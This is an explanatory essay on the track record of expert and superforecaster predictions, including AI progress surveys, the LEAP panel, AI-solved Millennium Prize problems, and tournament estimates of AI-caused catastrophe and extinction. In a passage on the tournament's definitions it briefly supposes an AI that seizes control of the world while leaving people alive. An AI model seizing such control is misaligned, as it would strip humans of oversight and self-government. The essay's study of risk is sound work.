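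The scoring rule is a larger part of the explanation. Mullins treated nearly every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, which is a strange way to judge a forecast of a quantity. The error in years is roughly the error in the quantity divided by how much the quantity changes each year, so a small error in a slowly changing quantity becomes a large error in years. Open Philanthropy's notes describe a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the forecast failed because the figure had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted window. Another forecast, about NASA's deep-space antennas in 1985, failed because the predicted arrangement was already in place in 1972.

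The same problem affects climate forecasts. If the world warms by 0.02°C a year, an error of only 0.1°C equals a timing error of five years. Mullins scored four of 15 forecasts from the climate panel's 1990 report as successes (27%, misprinted as 6.7% in the study's table). The sample is too small and the scoring rule too awkward to show that climate scientists forecast badly.

The panel's central projection did much better than this score suggests. It projected that without controls on emissions the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2°C to 0.5°C. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, at the low end of that range. Greenhouse gases also built up more slowly than the scenario assumed, so part of the error was in predicting emissions rather than the atmosphere's response to them. An older forecast, from 1972, put the concentration of carbon dioxide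 at 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year and passed 380 around 2005.

These successes are good evidence that some things about the world can be known thirty years ahead. They depend on long series of measurements and, for climate, on well-tested physics. A smooth curve without that support is not enough. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years annually. Kurzweil overstated this trend. He also assumed it would accelerate, relying as hedgehogs do on one big idea, that technological progress in general accelerates, in place of the missing measurements.

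### Which forecasts came true

Mullins looked for a combination of features that would predict a forecast's accuracy and found none. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the study accepted only statistical models that explained at least 80% of the variation in accuracy. It would have rejected a pattern that explained a fifth of the variation, even though such a pattern would have been well worth knowing about.

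Forecasts tended to do better when they continued a measured trend or when their subject was already under development. Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's sample, but most of them came from scenario exercises, so the method may partly explain the poor results. These findings fit the idea that expertise helps where causes work with some regularity.

Arb's researchers separated predictions about what a technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. In figures calculated from Karnofsky's tables, Asimov was right on 32% of his predictions about these interactions, Clarke on 40% and Heinlein on 19%. All three did better on predictions about capabilities, Asimov by a wide margin. Three writers are a small sample, and their capability forecasts may have been easier. Still, a person who warns of a catastrophe from a future invention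 has to be right about both whether the invention will work and what people and institutions will do once it exists, and a specialist's technical knowledge helps mainly with the first.

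## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave such a date. They classed 62 of these as expert and 33 as non-expert, and found the two groups almost indistinguishable. Human-level AI was placed 16 to 25 years ahead by 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an AI expert when it came to predicting these dates.

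That conclusion rests partly on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* notes that the published data do not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala evidently used records how each person arrived at a date, and one of its eight categories is "expert authority". That category included experts who relied on intuition and laypeople who relied on experts. It excluded experts who gave a model or an argument, so they were counted as non-experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

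Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them and found differences. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), 54% of the predicted dates were 10 to 25 years away and 8% were more than 75 years away. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%, and for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, they were 13% and 50%. The groups are small, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the AGI researchers may have been optimistic before they became experts.

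Neither version of the analysis measures accuracy, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived. The correction does not affect the original paper's other evidence against the experts. Their predictions were often fifty years apart, so most had to be badly wrong, and the experts got almost no feedback on this kind of task.

### What AI researchers say when asked

Collections of published predictions overrepresent people with strong views. Surveying a whole field reduces this problem. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, or 15% of those contacted.

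Both surveys included one question about when unaided machines would outperform people at every task and another about when they would do so in every occupation. The table gives the year by which the chance reaches 50% in the combined forecasts.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 answers to the task and occupation questions are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder.

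A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance for fixed numbers of years, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years. Grace and colleagues average the two, so their headline date of 2047 depends on weighting them equally. People with a settled belief would give the same answer either way, so many AI researchers apparently form their belief in response to the question.

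The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is not by itself evidence that the earlier forecasts were too cautious. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and good forecasters change their minds when they get surprising news. Repeated shifts towards earlier dates would be a sign of bias, because forecasters who expect to move to an earlier date should do so now. The survey forecasts contain only one large shift, since they had moved by just one year between 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates.

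Narrower milestones are easier to check. The 2023 respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, to take the longest. They gave AI an even chance of being able to do so by about 2050, ten years after they expected a machine to be able to wire a new house. AI solved two Millennium Prize Problems in 2026.

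### A year of forecasts, scored

Short-range forecasts have done better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later helped compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Most of the forecasters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Their views were not typical of the field. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

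The first five rows of the table are benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. The starting levels include any available results for o3, a model OpenAI had just announced.

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
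| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast beat a prediction of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-Bench Verified. It was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents had judged Cybench by how hard it looked instead of extending the recent trend, the simple rule that also beat Tetlock's experts. Others expected companies to avoid publicizing high hacking scores.

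The largest error was on revenue. Many respondents assumed that it would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Part of the error came from the survey, which used a starting figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Even with an up-to-date total of about $6.4 billion, tripling would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low. Forecasters did not consistently expect too little change, however. They expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did, and a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. They did best where they could extend a trend in published scores, and worse on how businesses and voters would respond. Science-fiction writers were similarly better at predicting what machines would do than how society would use them.

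Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability of models to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three levels rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Three related decisions by one company are too few to show poor judgment. In the worst forecast, the 30%, many respondents doubted that a model could invent a truly new biological threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher level by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training.

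Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The scores did not favor either timeline, because people can agree on how fast scores will rise and still disagree about how much the scores mean.

### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to build a longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts whom policymakers would consult: prominent computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a large sample of the public answer the same questions. Tetlock is one of the project's authors.

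Panelists receive a new survey each month. For quantities, they give a median and a range, and they are asked to explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer per question than the forecasters in Tetlock's 25-year study. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4%, and that AI would use 7% of the country's electricity. Most of the forecasts are for 2027, 2030 or 2040, so hardly any have been scored yet.

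Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, and the superforecasters mostly agreed with them. Individuals disagreed a great deal, however, so someone's profession is a poor guide to what they will predict. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

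As first published, the report misstated one of its headline results, giving the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. Panelists had actually estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of events. An expert who is sure that 23% will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, but may think rapid progress has no chance of happening. The same answer is right for an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Readers noticed the problem, and the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". We still don't know which question the respondents thought they were answering, so the figure is poor evidence of what they believe about AI. The institute had a good reason to word the question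 indirectly, because it can score forecasts against a future vote, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid.

Later results need similar care. In April and May 2026 the panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, meaning affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050, but that date assumes the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the implied chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 40% (50% of 80%).

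In the same survey, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

On a narrower question, AI then progressed faster than the panel expected. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before an AI system's success rate falls below 80%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that panelists had expected over eight months had happened in under three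 weeks.

### The Millennium Prize question

The clearest surprise for the panel so far came from mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems, and by mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. LEAP's panelists then estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median estimate for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040 the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them said less than 30% and another quarter said more than 81%.

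Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2%, 40% and 80%. He explains his forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He first notes that the question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which will not consider a solution until two years after its publication. A proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he put the chance for that date close to zero.

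For the later dates, Mayland looked for a base rate. He thought one solution in 25 years was too high, because the problems had been around for about a century on average before anyone offered a prize. (A rate of one every 25 years implies about a 20% chance of a solution between mid-2025 and the end of 2030. That matches the panel's median, though the rate includes solutions found without AI.) He wasn't sure how much weight to give AI's rising scores on mathematics tests. He also kept in mind that tasks that are hard for people are sometimes easy for machines.

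The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. At the start of 2025, Hassabis said the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and press reports suggested it was the one about the Navier–Stokes equations. Mayland considered whether this was hype from an interested party and decided to take it seriously. Finally, he imagined having been wrong in each direction and concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

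He was right about that. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased AI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). The equations describe how liquids and gases move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they always have physically meaningful solutions (Freiberger, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, 2026). The proof shows that they don't, because a smoothly moving fluid can reach a point at which some quantity becomes infinite. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI, Claude. Computers have checked every step of both proofs.

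Even OpenAI's own staff, who set the system to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, "didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody can schedule. They distinguished "grind", which progresses at a fairly predictable rate given money and effort, from insight, which does not. The Navier–Stokes proof blurs this distinction, since OpenAI got its insight by running up to 10,000 copies of an AI agent for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars.

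### How the two-year rule affects the score

LEAP's question has not formally resolved. It resolves to "yes" if there are "credible reports" from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, have found a solution, and to "no" otherwise. If the amount of AI assistance is in doubt, a panel of five mathematicians decides whether it was substantial. The criteria do not include winning the prize.

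The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules require that a proposed solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, that at least two years have passed since then, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The full rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) give the institute sole discretion to judge acceptance. On Mayland's strict reading, only a decision under these rules counts. The 2027 question must then resolve to "no", because neither proof existed in 2025. The 2030 question can resolve to "yes" only if a qualifying outlet publishes one of the proofs by the end of 2028 and the institute acts promptly. For the Poincaré conjecture, the institute's announcement came seven years after publication. On a looser reading, a public statement by the institute that AI has solved a problem would be enough, and the question could resolve much sooner.

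The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. That may not matter, because the institute doesn't accept direct submissions and none of its three conditions involves a claim.

The choice of reading could reverse which forecast scores better. If the 2030 question resolves to "yes", the panel's 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 and Mayland's 40% gets a better 0.36. If it resolves to "no" because of a publishing delay, the panel gets 0.04 and Mayland 0.16, and the forecasters who expected less from AI will look wiser. For 2027, Mayland's 2% would score an almost perfect 0.0004 on the strict reading, although AI solved two of the problems more than a year before the deadline. Anyone using such scores to judge how well people foresee technology has to check whether a forecast was right about what AI could do or about formalities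 such as publication dates.

The same ambiguity makes the panel's 20% hard to interpret. Some panelists may have thought that AI would probably solve a problem by 2030 but that the institute would be slow to say so. Even allowing for this, the proofs came early. If the chance was the same every month, a 20% chance of a proof by the end of 2028, which would leave time for the two-year wait, implies about a 7% chance of a proof within the first 14 months, when the first one came. A 20% chance of a proof by the end of 2030 implies about 5%.

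An event with a 5% or 7% chance is surprising but not extraordinary, and the second proof adds less evidence than it seems to, because both came from the same rapid improvement in AI. The evidence for a pattern is several misses taken together. The AI researchers of 2023 put the same milestone more than twenty years too late, the AI Digest forecasters were too low on Cybench and revenue, and LEAP's panelists were probably too low on METR's test. Participants in the 2022 tournament on extinction risk also misjudged AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews some of that tournament's questions. These misses are not a random sample, since people write more about surprises than about forecasts that came out roughly right.

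Hassabis's remark now looks prescient, though a rival company produced the proof. But industry leaders make many predictions, and Muehlhauser criticized writers on old forecasts for picking out the best one afterwards. Still, the remark suggests that a listener who ignores people with a commercial interest may discard real information along with the hype.

### What faster progress implies about danger

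Experts who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its danger. A forecast of disaster by some date combines the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then with the chance that it causes a disaster if it does. Surprising progress directly affects only the first estimate. Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance of such AI by 2050 and a 5% chance of disaster if it arrives, for an overall risk of 2%. If the proofs of 2026 lead her to raise the 40% to 60%, the overall risk rises to 3%. That is a large relative increase, but she would still think disaster unlikely.

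AI researchers seem to have judged when advanced AI will arrive separately from how dangerous it will be. Between 2022 and 2023, their expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, while their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent stayed at 5% on one wording of the question and 10% on another. Neither wording included a deadline, so respondents could consistently expect the technology sooner without thinking it more dangerous. The medians may also have stayed the same because people repeat a round number without much thought.

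Speed can change the second judgment too. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect and that safety measures lag behind as a result. If making AI safe takes a certain number of years of research, capabilities that arrive earlier leave less time for it. But AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may also speed up safety research, and none of the forecasts scored so far shows which effect is larger. An expert who thinks the danger depends on whether safety research keeps up with capabilities has good reason to revise her estimate after a surprise like this, though she can't determine from the proofs alone how much to revise it.

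The missed forecast about biological threats is more closely connected to danger than either proof, because it concerned help that a person could use to cause mass harm. The forecasters who got it wrong were unusually worried about AI, so complacency is unlikely to explain the error. But the forecast covered only what a model can help someone do. The chance that somebody uses that help to kill people also depends on how many want to, what materials they can get and who is watching them, and a specialist in AI may know little about any of these.

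## What happened when experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction?

Until 2022, the best-known estimates of the risk to humanity as a whole came from one person, the philosopher Toby Ord. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Ord counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, so his estimates cover more than extinction.

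Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger wanted many people to estimate the risks by answering the same questions. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and early signs of the long-run outcome are hard to find. From June to October 2022, Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues therefore ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants also had to explain their forecasts and try to change one another's minds.

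### Participants, questions and rewards

The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary that Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute swaps the two numbers, but its own tables show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI.) The experts worked on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Karger said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that about 500 people had applied. He called the participants a convenience sample. They represent people who were willing to spend four months on the project, and he does not claim that they represent experts at large.

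All participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe and of extinction from several causes, mostly by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction meant that the human population falls below 5,000. Under these definitions, an AI that seized control of the world but left people alive would count as neither. The organizers spent about six months on the definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for everything from annoyance to the end of humanity. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, and some answered all of them.

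In the first of four stages, participants forecast privately. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other on a website. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasons, and its members could revise once more. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

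The organizers set money aside to reward accuracy on the short-range questions in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. A payment due in 2100 would not motivate anyone, so on long-range questions participants could earn rewards by predicting each other's answers. The published extinction estimates are mainly the participants' own beliefs, which were not directly rewarded.

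### How likely did they think extinction was?

The table gives median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters gave a median estimate of 9% for the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and experts gave a median of 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

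The experts and superforecasters agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which past impacts provide a base rate. On nuclear weapons and AI, where both groups had to rely much more on judgment, the experts' estimates were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might be more alarmed about everything, but they were not more alarmed about natural causes.

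The superforecasters' estimates for the listed causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. That sum includes the 0.012% they gave for engineered or natural pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament. In Tetlock's experiment on Quebec, by contrast, the parts had added up to more than the whole. Medians for separate questions need not add up, and the total can include dangers that nobody listed. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the smallest figures as precise.

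The estimates for AI differ by date as well as by group. These come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
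| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. More than a third of the extinction risk that experts estimated for the century fell before 2050, compared with only about a twelfth of the risk that superforecasters estimated. The groups therefore disagreed partly about when AI becomes dangerous.

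The superforecasters and experts disagreed much less about whether an AI catastrophe would lead to extinction than about whether one would happen. Dividing each group's extinction figure for 2100 by its catastrophe figure gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. This calculation is rough because it uses medians, but it suggests that the two groups gave similar odds that an AI that killed a tenth of humanity would kill almost everyone. Several teams had argued that AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places, but that argument concerns the step from catastrophe to extinction, on which the groups disagreed less.

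### The public's answers, and how to change them

The organizers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. Karger's first thought was that he could have just asked random people on the internet.

The organizers then asked the same people again, after showing them the known probabilities of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning. The median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than before. In a follow-up, the organizers removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. Those respondents apparently meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", and their number depended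 on what they had been shown.

According to Karger, a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then gave a figure of about 15%.

Nobody has yet run the experiment on the experts or the superforecasters. An employee of the institute, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If a list of rare events cut the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only ten, it would fall below the superforecasters' estimate made without a list.

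### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. The experts' median halved, but this is weak evidence of persuasion. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and they were not, because the participants had been talking to one another for months. Karger thinks news about AI safety at the time may have reassured some experts. Dropout may also have affected the result. A commenter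 on the announcement, citing the full report, noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Karger doubts that the people who left would have changed their minds much, but nobody can check this.

Karger read the discussions as they happened and found some excellent, while others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's book and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should defer to one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the announcement described a slow and tiring process. One, whose team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. Another kept wanting to set up calls because typed comments days apart seemed inadequate for such a complicated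 subject.

Another possible explanation, from Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they could not be proved wrong in their lifetimes. If they had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes, four months of sharing their best arguments should have brought them closer together. To support this explanation, the researchers report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range, and overestimated how worried others were.

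The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts is not strong evidence of bias. Someone who believes AI will become deadly only after it surpasses human ability should make ordinary forecasts about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. Forecasters' misjudgment of other participants' views is harder to excuse, because they could learn about those participants' forecasts during the tournament.

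The tournament also rewarded persuading others more than changing one's mind. Participants could win a prize for a convincing explanation, but they got nothing for admitting that someone else's was better unless doing so improved a short-range forecast. Their failure to agree therefore shows only that this kind of online debate does not settle the matter. A different kind of debate might, although a smaller group that later argued about AI for 50 to 100 hours each also still disagreed widely.

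### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the middle of a class and its third percentile.

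Individual participants did not beat a forecast of "no change" or a rule that continues the current trend. Tetlock's experts had failed the same test in the 1980s and 1990s. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend rule.

The institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both. But their success is not evidence about the risk of extinction, because the "no change" rule gives extinction a 0% chance every year and would be right every year until extinction happened.

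The participants underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three benchmarks and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
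| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group forecast the four results well, but the experts did clearly better. The Olympiad result alone favours them by a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The combined ratio would be about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent. They are far from independent, because a general improvement in language models contributed to all of them, so the fair figure is somewhere between the two.

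The superforecasters did better than the experts on other questions, which made up for those where they did worse. Both groups were too optimistic about two climate technologies, but the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

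In both fields, the experts had predicted more technological change than the superforecasters, so they made smaller errors about AI but larger ones about climate technology. Specialists in Tetlock's first study also tended to predict change, which made their forecasts less accurate. The overall tie between the groups in 2025 depends on how many questions came from each field, and the experts might well have won a tournament with more questions about AI.

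The institute found no relation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy, and estimates of long-range risk did not rise or fall consistently from one group to the next. All the correlations were close to zero.

The missing correlation is disappointing but not surprising, because Karger had found that short-range forecasts hardly differed between the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. When two camps make the same predictions for 2024, the events of 2024 cannot show which of them is right about 2100. Accuracy on questions about hydrogen also has no obvious bearing on understanding AI. The missing correlation therefore does not count against either side, but it means that the track record, which looked like the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, does not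 yet help anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book about superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. As with Hubinger's forecast, a "yes" would be strong evidence for the more worried side, but a "no" would be only slight evidence for the other.

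### A newer panel's estimates

In May and June 2026, members of LEAP, the standing panel that forecasts AI progress, estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused directly by AI, using the same threshold of 10% of the population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI in 2030. With slow progress, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

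| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In a scenario of rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow-progress scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

The 2022 figure that matches the 10% is the 12% for catastrophe. The 3% from that year was for extinction, so setting it beside the 10% doesn't show that experts have become more frightened. Even the comparison with the 12% is loose, because the 2022 estimate was unconditional, while each LEAP figure assumes a particular speed of progress. To get an overall estimate, a panelist would have to weight the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios by their likelihood. Someone who gave them chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and thought the corresponding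 risks were 2%, 4% and 10%, would have an overall estimate of 4.2%. The groups also differ, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy specialists, whereas the 12% came from about 30 specialists in AI.

If each panelist's overall estimate lies between their own estimates for slow and rapid progress, the median overall estimate must be between 2% and 10%. That range is below the 12% estimated in 2022, even though AI has since advanced faster than either group in the earlier tournament expected.

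Participants in the same survey also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, so the superforecasters do not simply dismiss harm from AI.

### Why the two groups disagreed

The experts may have been unusually worried about human extinction to begin with, since few people study it without first believing that it is a realistic possibility. The organizers advertised for participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as a grave danger. According to a passage from the full report quoted under the announcement, 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's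 meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Self-selection can greatly affect these estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before hearing any of the speakers, people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University gave an average chance of 50.5% that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% on nearly the same question.

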